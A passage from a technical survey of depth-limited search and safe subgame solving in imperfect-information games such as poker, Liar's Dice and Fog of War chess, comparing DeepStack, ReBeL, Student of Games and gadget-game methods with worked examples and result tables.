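Suppose CFR starts with equal probabilities in the modified rock-paper-scissors. The opponent's best reply is rock, so a perfect network would return 0 for rock, +1 for paper and −2 for scissors. CFR then moves to 20% rock and 80% paper. The best reply to that is scissors, which changes the values to +2, −2 and 0 and moves CFR back towards rock. The average over all passes approaches 40/40/20. The overall value of the belief would only have shown that CFR was losing, while the separate values also show how to improve. The 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues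 proves in general that infoset values give a slope of the belief's value function.

DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), which plays heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, was the first program to beat professionals in this way. It solves a new, small game at each decision. Between decisions it stores only its own range and a value for each hand the opponent could have, which it uses to keep the new solution from giving the opponent more than they could already get. A depth limit of four actions reduces the game from more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. DeepStack also considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything. This leaves about 10⁷ decision points, which it solves in under five seconds on one graphics card.

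DeepStack's main networks have seven hidden layers of 500 nodes. Their input is the size of the pot, the public cards and the two ranges, with similar hands grouped into 1,000 clusters. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on 10 million random situations after the fourth public card, each solved to the end of the game. They used that network to solve a million random situations after the third public card, and trained another network on the results. They prove that if the network's errors are below ε and each solution uses T passes of CFR, exploitability is less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. The proof doesn't cover the restriction to a few bet sizes, which DeepStack needs to play at human speed.

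### A choice of continuation strategies

The second remedy keeps single histories at the leaves but lets the opponent adapt. In the method of Brown, Sandholm and Amos, the opponent chooses a strategy for the rest of the game when play reaches the depth limit. She must make the same choice at all histories she cannot tell apart. If the options in the modified rock-paper-scissors are always rock, always paper and always scissors, each leaf has three values instead of a single 0, and solving the small game gives 40/40/20.

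This provably works in general for a player who has followed an equilibrium strategy so far. She needs to know the value of each leaf against every deterministic continuation, and how much the opponent's best response earns at each infoset where the search begins. A large game has far too many continuations to list, but even a few produce many combined strategies because the opponent chooses separately at each infoset. For example, ten options at each of 100 infosets make 10¹⁰⁰ combined strategies.

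The options come from a *blueprint*, a rough equilibrium strategy for the whole game that the program computes in advance. One way to produce them is to bias the blueprint, for example by multiplying the opponent's probability of folding by ten and rescaling. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, the biased strategies would still be best responses to it, so they are sensible strategies for an opponent to try. The other way is to solve the limited game with the options available so far, compute an approximate best response to the solution, add that response to the options, and repeat.

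In a shortened form of hold'em, Brown and colleagues measured the exploitability of a response to a bet size that was missing from the blueprint. With one option per leaf, the search was more exploitable than treating the bet as one of the sizes in the blueprint. With 16 options, its exploitability was close to that of a strategy computed with the bet size included from the start. The game it searched was about 10,000 times smaller than one running to the end of the hand.

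The program queries a leaf's continuation values only once, while a network over ranges must run again whenever the strategies change, which happens about 500 times in a typical solution. Continuation values are also easier to learn, because they come from best responses to a single strategy, and computing an equilibrium takes roughly a thousand times as much computation as computing a best response. However, the continuation method needs a good blueprint, while a network over ranges can learn from scratch through self-play without one. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) adopted the continuation method to avoid a second phase of training, and *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) used it in Goofspiel, a card game, and Liar's Dice.

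### Learning the values through self-play

DeepStack's random training situations are mostly ones that sensible players would never reach. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to learning Go from boards with stones placed at random. Their own program, ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning), trains on situations from its own games. It repeats the following loop:

1. Start from a public belief state, initially the one at the beginning of the game, and build the *subgame* that follows from it, down to a depth limit.
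2. Run T passes of CFR, and on each pass query the value network at the leaves with the ranges that the current strategies produce.
3. Average the values of the starting infosets over all passes, and add the result to the network's training data.
4. Pick a pass at random, follow its strategies to a leaf, and start again from the public belief state there, until the game ends.

The network therefore learns from solutions that used its own earlier estimates. True results enter near the end of the game, and over many games they affect the estimates for earlier positions. The random choice in step 4 matters because CFR queries the network on every pass, so the network must also be accurate for the ranges that poor early strategies produce. One player also sometimes moves at random to reach situations that the current strategies avoid. An optional second network learns the strategies and gives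 CFR a better starting point.

Brown and colleagues prove that with an idealized network, which simply stores the latest value for each belief, the errors fall to at most C/√T for every public belief state that can occur in play, where C depends on the game. They also prove that if the value errors are at most δ, ReBeL plays a (δC₁ + δC₂/√T)-equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain more than this amount by changing strategy. The guarantee holds in any two-player zero-sum game, although a real network only approximates the idealized one.

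### An equilibrium of the subgame can be a bad strategy

To play this well, ReBeL can't just solve the current subgame and use the solution. In Kuhn poker with b = 1/3, folding every queen to a bet is part of an equilibrium of the subgame that begins with the bet. But folding every queen raises the value of betting a jack from −1 to −1/2, while checking the jack is worth −1, so the second player would bluff with every jack. The subgame treats her range as fixed, so a reply can be part of an equilibrium there even if it would have led her to bet differently.

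More accurate ranges don't help because, as in biased matching pennies, an exactly correct belief leaves several replies tied for best, and the slightest error makes a single predictable reply the best.

ReBeL addresses this by running its training procedure during real games too. It stops at a random pass of CFR, plays the strategy from that pass and assumes that the opponent's strategy also comes from it. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, the strategy from a single pass may play only rock or only paper, but the average over the random choice of pass is an equilibrium. An opponent who knows the procedure but not the random number therefore cannot exploit ReBeL. Early passes can produce very poor strategies, so Brown and colleagues suggest versions of CFR that give them little or no weight.

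ReBeL must use the same search algorithm and number of passes in real games as in training, and it must keep to its chosen strategy until the end of the subgame. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2023) avoids these limits by returning to DeepStack's method of storing a value for each of the opponent's hands. The program learns through self-play, like ReBeL, but it can search much longer in a match than in training. A single network outputs both values and suggested strategies, and the search tree grows towards promising lines instead of stopping at a fixed depth.

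In *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to the referee's game itself. Nayyar and colleagues proved in 2013 that when players share the same payoff, an optimal plan in the referee's game, where strategies are announced, is also optimal in the original game. This result does not hold for opponents. The second player hears the first player's strategy before choosing her own, so she can play any best response to it, and the first player can no longer change strategy to exploit her choice. An equilibrium of the referee's game can therefore correspond to a strategy in the original game that is as exploitable as possible.

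A slight change to the payoffs solves this problem. Each player gets a small bonus, weighted by a number α, for the entropy of her strategy, which measures how evenly she spreads her probabilities. Each subgame then has exactly one equilibrium, which must be the continuation of the equilibrium of the whole game. Solving the referee's game therefore also solves the original game with the same bonus. However, the result is an equilibrium for the changed payoffs, so it may be exploitable in the game without the bonus. In a game of T moves, its exploitability is at most αT|log ε|, where ε is the probability of each action under uniform play at the infoset with the most actions. For the modified rock-paper-scissors, this bound is about 2.2α.

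The example also shows how the belief can determine the right mix. With α = 0.01, the first player's equilibrium strategy differs from 40/40/20 by just enough to make scissors worth about 0.007 points less to the second player than rock or paper. With the bonus, her best reply to this strategy is unique and close to 40/40/20. A smaller α keeps the payoffs closer to the original game's, but in practice it also makes the reply more sensitive to small errors in the belief. Sokota and colleagues tested the idea on this game and on Kuhn poker, but not on a large game. Without the bonus, the strategy remained exploitable in the original rock-paper-scissors game even after the referee's game was almost solved. When they gradually reduced α, exploitability went to zero.

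### The programs against people and each other

In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries. It won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. A statistical method that removes much of the luck gave an estimate of 486. Eleven players finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. A program that looks for weaknesses one decision at a time found none in DeepStack. Against older programs, the same program had won over 3,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Such a search can only show that a strategy is exploitable, so its failure to find weaknesses in DeepStack is weaker evidence.

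Brown, Sandholm and Amos note that these professionals weren't specialists in the two-player game and that DeepStack had not beaten the best earlier programs, despite using over a million core hours (a core hour is one processor core working for an hour). Their own program, Modicum, needed 700 core hours for its blueprint and played on an ordinary four-core processor. It beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker competition, and Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 winner, which had used about two million core hours. Search with a single value per leaf lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the blueprint without search lost by 57 thousandths.

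| Program | Opponent | Margin, in thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | 492 |
| Modicum | Baby Tartanian8 | 6 ± 5 |
| Modicum | Slumbot | 11 ± 9 |
| ReBeL | Baby Tartanian8 | 9 ± 4 |
| ReBeL | Slumbot | 45 ± 5 |
| ReBeL | Dong Kim | 165 ± 69 |
| Student of Games | Slumbot | 7 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for Modicum and one standard deviation for ReBeL. Dong Kim, a leading specialist in the two-player game, did best of the four professionals who lost to the program Libratus in 2017. He played 7,500 hands against ReBeL, which took under two seconds per hand. In a smaller form of hold'em where exploitability can be computed, ReBeL did about as well as 125 passes of CFR over the full game. The same network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful.

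Student of Games beat Slumbot only narrowly, over 3.1 million hands, and is more important for the range of games it can play. The same algorithm played chess, Go and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player whose location is mostly hidden. In Scotland Yard it won 55% of games against the strongest previous program, which used determinization, even when that program ran 10 million simulations per move. In Go, AlphaZero won 398 of 400 games against it while running half as many simulations per move. Schmid and colleagues suspect that it lost because CFR, which lets it handle hidden information, is less efficient than Monte Carlo tree search when everything is visible.

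### One number for every possible hand

Every network that takes ranges as input needs an input for each infoset, or at least for each cluster of infosets. In hold'em, this means more than 2,000 inputs and more than 1,000 outputs, compared with 34 inputs and 4 outputs for a network that Brown, Sandholm and Amos trained to estimate continuation values. Generating ReBeL's training data took up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each. These requirements are high but manageable because a player never has more than 1,326 possible hands.

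Leaving unlikely hands out of the ranges means giving up the guarantees. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) treats the common-knowledge set as the smallest unit for a value function, because every history in it is linked to every other. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes ReBeL intractable in Reconnaissance Blind Chess. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Student of Games and suggest replacing the full list of infosets with samples from a generative model. In Stratego, each range would need more than 10³³ entries before the first move.

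## Solving a subgame without becoming more exploitable

A program that solves a subgame from the ranges alone can make its strategy much easier to beat, so DeepStack also stores a value for each of the opponent's hands. The same problem comes up whenever a program tries to improve a blueprint during play. In no-limit hold'em, the blueprint is usually coarse because it comes from solving an *abstraction*, a smaller version of the game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. Once play has gone far enough, *subgame solving* computes a finer strategy for the rest of the game.

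A subgame with hidden information starts from many histories. If it contains a history, it must also contain every history that can follow it and every history that either player can't tell apart from it. In poker, the subgame starts from every pair of hands that fits the public cards and bets.

### Assuming the opponent followed the blueprint

The most obvious method assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. The program uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each history at the start of the subgame, then solves the subgame as if chance had drawn the starting history with those probabilities. Brown and Sandholm (2017) call this *unsafe* subgame solving in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*.

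Suppose the blueprint in biased matching pennies has both sides choose heads half the time. The player then earns 1/2 if the opponent always chooses heads, which is 1/6 less than the equilibrium value of 2/3. Unsafe solving assumes the opponent will keep choosing heads half the time. Against that strategy, tails earns 1 and heads earns only 1/2, so the player always chooses tails. An opponent who switches to always choosing heads then loses nothing, so exploitability rises from 1/6 to 2/3.

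Brown and Sandholm's example, Coin Toss, shows that the right strategy can also depend on payoffs outside the subgame. Only the opponent sees how a coin lands. She can sell it, which on average earns her $0.50 for heads and costs her $0.50 for tails, or she can play on. If she plays on, the player guesses how the coin landed. She loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. The player may also forfeit, which gives her $1.

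The best strategy is to guess heads one time in four. The opponent then earns the same from playing on as from selling, and she averages zero. If the two selling prices were swapped, the best strategy would be to guess heads three times in four, even though the guessing subgame would be the same.

Suppose the blueprint has the opponent play on with probability 3/4 with heads and 1/2 with tails. When the opponent plays on, the coin is heads with probability 3/5, so unsafe solving always guesses heads. The opponent can respond by always selling with heads and always playing on with tails, which earns $0.75 on average.

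### Giving the opponent a way out

The first method with a guarantee came from Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*. It is now usually called Resolve. The program first computes, for each opponent infoset I at the start of the subgame, the most she could earn there against the blueprint. This is the *alternate value* v(I). It then builds and solves a gadget game:

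1. Chance draws a history from the start of the subgame, weighted by what chance and the player contributed to its reach probability. The weights leave out the opponent's contribution, so the program assumes nothing about how she has played.
2. The opponent sees her infoset I. She can stop and collect v(I), or enter the subgame.
3. If she enters, play continues under the ordinary rules.

The program keeps the player's half of the solution and throws away the opponent's. If v′(I) is the most the opponent can earn at I against the new strategy, the *margin* at I is

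M(I) = v(I) − v′(I).

Resolve looks for any strategy with M(I) ≥ 0 at every I. Solving the gadget game produces one. The opponent can always get v(I) by stopping, and the player can always hold her to v(I) by playing the blueprint, so at an equilibrium she gets exactly v(I). Entering therefore can't be worth more than v(I) to her, so M(I) ≥ 0.

Non-negative margins are enough for safety in the full game. The player's strategy outside the subgame hasn't changed, so an opponent could gain only by steering into an infoset that has become more valuable to her, and non-negative margins mean that no infoset has.

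This argument assumes that the program solves the gadget game exactly and that the alternate values are right. If the solution is off by ε and the alternate values by at most δ, Burch and colleagues prove that exploitability rises by at most (n − 1)δ + ε, where n is the number of opponent infosets at the start of the subgame. In hold'em n can be as high as 1,326, so in the worst case small errors in the alternate values raise exploitability far more than equal errors in solving.

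They tested this on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Starting from an almost exact equilibrium, they deleted the strategy for the second round and solved that round again during play. Exploitability kept falling towards zero as CFR ran longer with Resolve, but levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand with unsafe solving.

Burch and colleagues mainly wanted to save memory, since a list of values takes far less space than a strategy. By their estimate, a version of CFR built on this idea could solve limit hold'em in under 16 gigabytes, while the full strategy would take over 200 terabytes. Improving the blueprint was a secondary use, and Resolve does not optimize for it. *Solving Endgames in Large Imperfect-Information Games such as Poker* (Ha, 2016) writes Resolve as a linear program with constraints but nothing to maximize. The blueprint always satisfies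 the constraints, so Resolve can return it unchanged. If the Coin Toss blueprint forfeits one time in four, Resolve may keep forfeiting, even though guessing is always better.

CFR usually finds a better strategy than the blueprint anyway. In another Leduc test, the blueprint came from an abstraction that treated some different public cards as the same, and it was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Resolve reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000 passes, while unsafe solving ended at 0.39. However, unsafe solving won about 0.004 chips per hand more than Resolve against the blueprint.

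### Maximizing the smallest margin

Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, gave the program something to maximize. Their method, Maxmargin, looks for the strategy that makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

maximize over strategies: min over I of M(I).

In the gadget game for this, the opponent picks the infoset she wants to start from and has no option to stop. Chance then draws a history within that infoset, and all her payoffs there are reduced by v(I). She will pick the infoset with the smallest margin, which forces the player to raise that margin.

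Maxmargin is safe because the blueprint has a margin of zero everywhere, so the largest achievable smallest margin can't be negative. If the opponent's best response to the new strategy enters the subgame at I, exploitability also falls by at least the smallest margin times the probability that chance and the player bring play to I.

In the Coin Toss example, the blueprint guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. The opponent's alternate values are $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. The Maxmargin strategy never forfeits, and guesses heads 5/8 of the time and tails 3/8 of the time, which gives a margin of $0.25 at both infosets. This lowers the opponent's best possible average payoff from $0.50 to $0.375.

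Ha, who co-wrote the Maxmargin paper, compared Maxmargin, Resolve and unsafe solving on about 2,000 last-round subgames of no-limit hold'em, using an improved version of Nyx, the program that came second in a 2014 computer poker competition. The smallest margin, averaged over the subgames, was much larger for Maxmargin than for Resolve, and was negative for unsafe solving.

### When the constraint rules out the equilibrium

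In biased matching pennies, both safe methods fail to improve the blueprint at all. Let q be the new probability of heads. It is easier here to count what the opponent loses, which is q if she chose heads and 2(1 − q) if she chose tails. Against the blueprint she loses 0.5 and 1, so the margins are

- q − 1/2 if she chose heads
- 2(1 − q) − 1 = 1 − 2q if she chose tails.

The first is negative when q is below 1/2, and the second is negative when q is above 1/2. So Resolve and Maxmargin can only return the blueprint, q = 1/2, although the equilibrium is q = 2/3.

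*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* gives a more extreme example. If the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, then always playing rock is the only solution to both gadget games. An opponent who chose scissors always loses to the blueprint, so any other strategy would let her do a little better.

In both games, the constraint protects the player against an opponent who has made a bad mistake. Against the matching pennies blueprint, the opponent loses 1 by choosing tails but only 0.5 by choosing heads. The player could reduce her loss from tails, up to a point, without giving her a reason to choose it.

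### Counting the opponent's mistakes

Brown and Sandholm's *reach* subgame solving makes use of this slack. If the opponent had a better action earlier on her path to I, the difference in value is a *gift* to the player. Let g(I) be the sum of her gifts on the way to I. Reach Maxmargin then solves

maximize over strategies: min over I of [M(I) + g(I)].

Reach Resolve only requires each of these sums to be at least zero. The construction is the same as before, with v(I) raised by g(I).

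In biased matching pennies, an opponent who chose tails has given away 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one who chose heads has given away nothing. The two quantities are now q − 1/2 and 3/2 − 2q. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at the equilibrium q = 2/3. Both are then 1/6, and exploitability falls from 1/6 to zero. Reach Resolve would allow any q between 1/2 and 3/4.

Reach Maxmargin doesn't always find the equilibrium. In Coin Toss, an opponent who plays on with heads gives up the $0.50 she could have had by selling, so her alternate value there rises from 0 to $0.50. Reach Maxmargin then guesses heads half the time, which gives a margin of $0.50 at both infosets but still lets the opponent average $0.25. It doesn't choose the equilibrium strategy because it maximizes the smallest margin, and at the equilibrium the margins are 0 with heads and $1 with tails.

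| Method | Matching pennies: plays heads | Exploitability | Coin Toss: guesses heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 (forfeits 1/4) | $0.50 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | $0.75 |
| Resolve | 1/2 | 1/6 | several solutions | up to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 1/2 | 1/6 | 5/8 | $0.375 |
| Reach Maxmargin | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 | $0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 2/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

Gifts are harder to handle when there are several subgames. The program solves only the subgame that comes up, but it would have solved any other in the same way, so its strategy includes all the solutions. Suppose that after the opponent plays on in Coin Toss, a public coin flip sends the game to one of two identical guessing subgames. If the program changed its strategy in only one of them, it could let an opponent with heads earn $1 there. She would reach that subgame only half the time, so she would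 average $0.50, the same as for selling. If the program did this in both, she would earn $1 every time. It has to split the gift between the two subgames, for instance by allowing her $0.50 in each.

A gift shrinks if the program would also improve its play after a sale, because selling is then worth less than the blueprint suggests. Using the blueprint's figure is still safe, but the guaranteed reduction in exploitability requires a lower bound on the gift that holds whatever happens in the other subgames. In their experiments, Brown and Sandholm count gifts only from alternatives that would have ended the game immediately. Under that rule, biased matching pennies would have no gift, because heads and tails both lead into the subgame. The full gift is valid there only because there are no other subgames.

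### Using estimates for the alternate values

Another option is to set each alternate value to an estimate of what the opponent would earn if both sides played well, rather than comparing with the blueprint. In biased matching pennies the estimate is a loss of 2/3 at both infosets, and then even Resolve can only return 2/3. Brown and Sandholm prove that if the estimates are within Δ of the right values, Maxmargin's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the best that any change to the subgames could achieve. This bound replaces the guarantee of doing no worse than the blueprint, so a bad estimate can make the strategy more exploitable than before.

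Good estimates of expected winnings are easier to get than good strategies. In a version of hold'em that ends after the flop (the first three public cards), Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game. The resulting strategies for the two players were exploitable for 112 and 21 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but the estimate of the second player's expected winnings was 35 thousandths, close to the true value of about 37.

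Even with estimated alternate values, the constraint is too rigid. Suppose the opponent's alternate values at two infosets are 1 and 10. One strategy lowers them to 0.99 and 9.99, and another changes them to 1.01 and 0. The second is more attractive if the numbers are only estimates, but every safe method rejects it because one margin is slightly negative. Brown and Sandholm's remedy treats each alternate value as a random draw around its estimate, so a large gain at one infoset can outweigh a small violation at another.

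### Exploitability in poker

Brown and Sandholm measured all of these methods in hold'em variants small enough to compute exploitability. One variant ends after the flop and comes in a small and a large version, which differ in the available bets. The other ends after the fourth public card, the turn. The blueprints grouped the hands in the last round into a limited number of buckets, and subgame solving then worked without the grouping. Exploitability is in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

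| Method | Small flop game, 30,000 buckets | Large flop game, 2,000 buckets | Large flop game, 30,000 buckets | Turn game, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 9.1 | 165 | 41 | 346 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 38 | 397 | 79 |
| Resolve | 5.4 | 102 | 23 | 252 |
| Maxmargin | 4.3 | 78 | 20 | 234 |
| Reach Maxmargin | 4.1 | 72 | 19 | 234 |
| Reach Maxmargin, gifts not divided | 2.6 | 67 | 16 | 176 |
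| Resolve with estimates | 2.4 | 42 | 30 | 76 |
| Reach Resolve with randomized estimates | 2.3 | 39 | 10 | 73 |

Unsafe solving beat every strictly safe method in three of these columns, but in the fourth it made the blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. Without a guarantee, we can't predict which outcome a program will get.

The safe version of reach solving improved little on Maxmargin because each gift had to be divided among 1,755 possible flops, and most of the shares went unused. Giving every subgame the full gift lowered exploitability in every test in the table but weakens the theoretical guarantees. In another experiment, multiplying gifts by about 1,000 gave the best performance, while multiplying them by 100,000 did worse than Maxmargin.

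### Solving again after each action

In *nested* subgame solving, a program solves a new subgame whenever play moves on, using the last solution as its blueprint. If each step is safe, exploitability can't rise above that of the original blueprint. Schmid and colleagues use this kind of re-solving in Student of Games, and DeepStack uses it too.

Nested solving also helps when the opponent makes a bet that the abstraction lacks. Earlier programs rounded the bet, so that $101 counted as $100. Brown and Sandholm's program instead solves a subgame that begins after the actual bet. The blueprint has no value for such a bet, so the program estimates it as the most the opponent could have earned at the same infoset using the bets in the abstraction. This estimate should be good if the abstraction already contains a few nearly optimal bets, but the strict guarantee no longer holds.

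In an experiment to measure the difference, one side could bet half the pot, three quarters of it or all of it, and the other side's blueprint didn't include the three-quarter bet. Rounding was exploitable for 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 150 for Resolve, 148 for unsafe solving, 122 for Maxmargin and 119 for nested reach Maxmargin. Unsafe solving also had to solve a larger game, starting from before the bet, because it needs the probability that each hand makes the bet and the blueprint doesn't contain it.

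Libratus used nested solving, starting at the third betting round and solving again after every later bet by its opponents. In its 2017 match against four professionals, it won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands.

### Choosing among the gadget game's solutions

A gadget game can have infinitely many equilibria, and a solver returns whichever one it reaches. All of them are safe, but they can differ greatly in the full game. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* shows this with a game that has three equally likely states. The player can recognize only state 1, and the opponent only state 3. Each chooses heads or tails. In states 2 and 3, the player earns 1 for a match and nothing otherwise. In state 1, the player earns 2 for a match, 1 for playing heads against tails, and nothing for playing tails against heads.

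At equilibrium, the player chooses heads two times in three in state 1 and half the time otherwise. A blueprint that differs only by always choosing tails in state 1 is exploitable for 4/9. This mistake makes the opponent's alternate value in states 1 and 2 so good that she always stops there in Resolve's gadget game. State 1 then never comes up, so every choice in it is equally good for the solver, which may leave the mistake in place. The same can happen with Maxmargin. Both gadget games have one solution with exploitability 4/9 and another with 0.

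The proposed fix forces the opponent to enter every infoset with at least some tiny probability, then shrinks that probability to zero. The player must therefore choose sensibly even where the opponent would avoid entering. The paper calls the result a *gadget game sequential equilibrium*. It proves that for every ordinary solution there is a refined one that is at least as good for the player at every opponent infoset at the start of the subgame. The tiny probabilities can be based on the blueprint, so that the infosets the opponent would probably hold count most. The method then uses the same information as unsafe solving but remains safe. CFR needs only a small change, though it may take more passes to converge.

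The paper tested this on Leduc hold'em, a five-card version of Goofspiel and a small version of Liar's Dice, with 45 blueprints for each game. Refined solutions were never more exploitable than ordinary ones from the same gadget game, and were sometimes less than half as exploitable. With probabilities taken from the blueprint, Resolve did about as well as unsafe solving when the blueprint was poor. As the blueprints improved, unsafe solving got worse but Resolve did not.

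In Leduc hold'em, refined Resolve beat refined Maxmargin, contrary to the common view that Maxmargin is simply an improved version of Resolve. A small example shows how this can happen. A player tries to match the opponent's hidden choice of heads or tails for a prize of 1, but may instead forfeit and lose 1. If the blueprint forfeits half the time and plays heads otherwise, Maxmargin must play heads three-quarters of the time, because it improves both infosets by the same amount and so keeps the blueprint's preference for heads. Resolve also allows the equilibrium, an even split between heads and tails.

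In matches with depth-limited search on larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, Maxmargin did badly in Goofspiel and unsafe solving did badly in Liar's Dice. Refined Resolve did well in both. Nobody has yet reported the same comparison for full hold'em or Fog of War chess.

### What every method has to list first

All these methods start by building the whole common-knowledge set, as Zhang and Sandholm pointed out in 2021, or at least a sample meant to stand in for it. The gadget game needs an alternate value for every infoset the opponent might hold. For each of those infosets, it also needs the player's strategy at every infoset the player might hold from the opponent's point of view, and so on until no new histories appear.

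The safety proofs depend on each subgame containing every history linked to any of its histories. As a result, two subgames that begin at the same stage never share an infoset. The program would compute the same solution whichever of its possible hands it held, so the separate solutions fit together into one strategy. If it solved a smaller game around its own hand, the solutions for different hands could conflict, and each could be computed on the assumption that the program still followed the blueprint with its other hands.

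In two-player hold'em the set is small enough to list, and methods that exploit the structure of poker bring the work of solving closer to that for a set of about a thousand histories. For Fog of War chess, Zhang and Sandholm's 2026 paper gives a figure of 10¹⁸ positions. A program that listed a billion per second would need more than thirty years just to list them all once.

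## Counting, listing and sampling the possible states

The size of a common-knowledge set, 10¹⁸ positions in Fog of War chess, is one measure of how much information is hidden in a game. The simplest measure is the size of an infoset. A program that lists every position in an infoset needs enough memory to hold them all, and a program that uses determinization needs a representative sample of them.

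The number of infosets per public state matters most for networks that take ranges as input, like those of DeepStack and ReBeL, while the size of the common-knowledge set matters most for subgame solving with a gadget game. That set contains the compatible combinations of both players' infosets, so it can be almost as large as the square of the number of infosets. The last measure is the longest chain of knowledge, which is the greatest number of steps between two histories in the same common-knowledge set. It limits how many orders of knowledge a program could ever need, so it matters for methods that keep only the first few. For games between teams, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of how much teammates know that the rest of the team doesn't.

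In two-player hold'em, a player who has seen her own cards knows that her opponent has one of 1,225 hands, out of 1,326 in the full deck. Poker programs can avoid visiting all 1.6 million pairs of hands. At a showdown, a solver needs to know how often each hand beats the opponent's range. It can sort the hands by strength, go through them once with a running total of the weaker hands' probabilities, and correct for hands that share a card. The work then grows with the number of hands instead of the number of pairs. Zhang and Sandholm credit shortcuts of this kind to a 2011 paper by Michael Johanson and colleagues. They say that Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player hold'em in 2019, would not have been feasible without these shortcuts.

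These shortcuts rely on the rules of poker, and most other games hide far more:

| Game | Possibilities for one player | Possibilities for all players together |
|---|---|---|
| Hold'em, two players | 1,225 opposing hands | About 1.6 million pairs of hands |
| Fog of War chess | 17,264 positions on average, 2 × 10⁹ or more in extreme cases | At least 4 × 10¹⁸ positions in extreme cases |
| Stratego | Over 10³³ opposing setups | Over 10⁶⁶ pairs of setups |
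| Hanabi, five players | At most 390,625 hands of her own | Over 5 × 10²⁷ deals |
| Dou dizhu | At most 2.3 × 10⁹ deals | Over 3 × 10²⁴ deals |
| Legends of Code and Magic | About 2¹⁰¹ (2.5 × 10³⁰) hidden states | Not reported |

All the figures except the one for Fog of War chess are for the start of play. The number of Stratego setups and the totals for Hanabi and dou dizhu come from Sokota and colleagues' 2025 paper, and the figure for Legends of Code and Magic comes from Rubin. The average for Fog of War chess comes from 1,000 games played by Obscuro, the program in Zhang and Sandholm's 2026 paper.

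The Stratego figure is easy to check. Forty pieces can be arranged on forty squares in 40! ways, and dividing by the number of ways to swap identical pieces (eight Scouts, six Bombs, five Miners and so on) gives about 1.4 × 10³³.

The two columns can differ greatly. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees everyone's hand except her own. In a five-player game each player holds four cards, and there are 25 kinds of card, so a player has at most 25⁴ = 390,625 possible hands to consider. An outside observer sees nobody's cards and has to consider every possible deal.

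In dou dizhu, the landlord holds 20 of the 54 cards and plays against two opponents with 17 each. The 34 cards the landlord can't see can be split between the opponents in about 2.3 billion ways. Each opponent faces the same number of possibilities, because three of the landlord's cards are public. In games like this, sampling from one player's infoset is therefore much easier than representing the public belief state.

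### The largest sets in Fog of War chess

The bound of 10¹⁸ comes from a legal game in which both players spend their first eight moves pushing every pawn two squares, from 1. a4 a5 to 8. h4 h5. Neither takes a pawn, although both could. White's pawns now fill the fourth rank and Black's fill the fifth, so no pawn can move forward. From then on, both players only move their other eight pieces around the 24 squares behind their own pawns.

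Neither player learns anything about the other's arrangement. Bishops, rooks and queens cannot see past their own pawns, and a knight that jumps over them reaches only the enemy pawns. The number of ways to arrange one side's pieces is the product of these choices:

- 12 light squares for one bishop and 12 dark squares for the other
- 22 remaining squares for the queen, then 21 for the king
- 20 · 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of squares for the knights
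- 18 · 17 / 2 = 153 pairs of squares for the rooks.

Each player's pieces can be arranged in 12 · 12 · 22 · 21 · 190 · 153, or about 1.9 × 10⁹, ways. White knows her own arrangement but cannot rule out any of Black's, so her infoset contains about two billion positions. The common-knowledge set also includes every arrangement of White's pieces, because Black cannot rule any of them out, so its size is the square of that number, about 4 × 10¹⁸.

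Zhang and Sandholm count positions here. There are far more histories, since many orders of moves can lead to the same position. They also point out that infosets almost never get this large in real games, because both sides try to gain information. But an infoset can still grow from hundreds of positions to millions and shrink back to hundreds within a few moves.

### Nine steps between two positions

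This set is huge, but its chains are short, since any two of its positions are at most two steps apart, as with the setups in Stratego. Long chains can appear much earlier in a game, when there are far fewer positions. The two positions from the introduction, 1. Nc3 g5 2. Nh3 d5 and 1. Nf3 e5 2. h3 Qh4, are an example.

In both of them, White knows the whole board. In the first, her knights attack both of the black pawns that have moved, and in the second her knight attacks the pawn on e5 and the queen on h4. Still, nine steps connect the two positions. Here is one such chain, starting from the first position:

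1. Black sees the knight on h3 but not the one on c3. White might have started with a quiet pawn move: 1. b3 g5 2. Nh3 d5.
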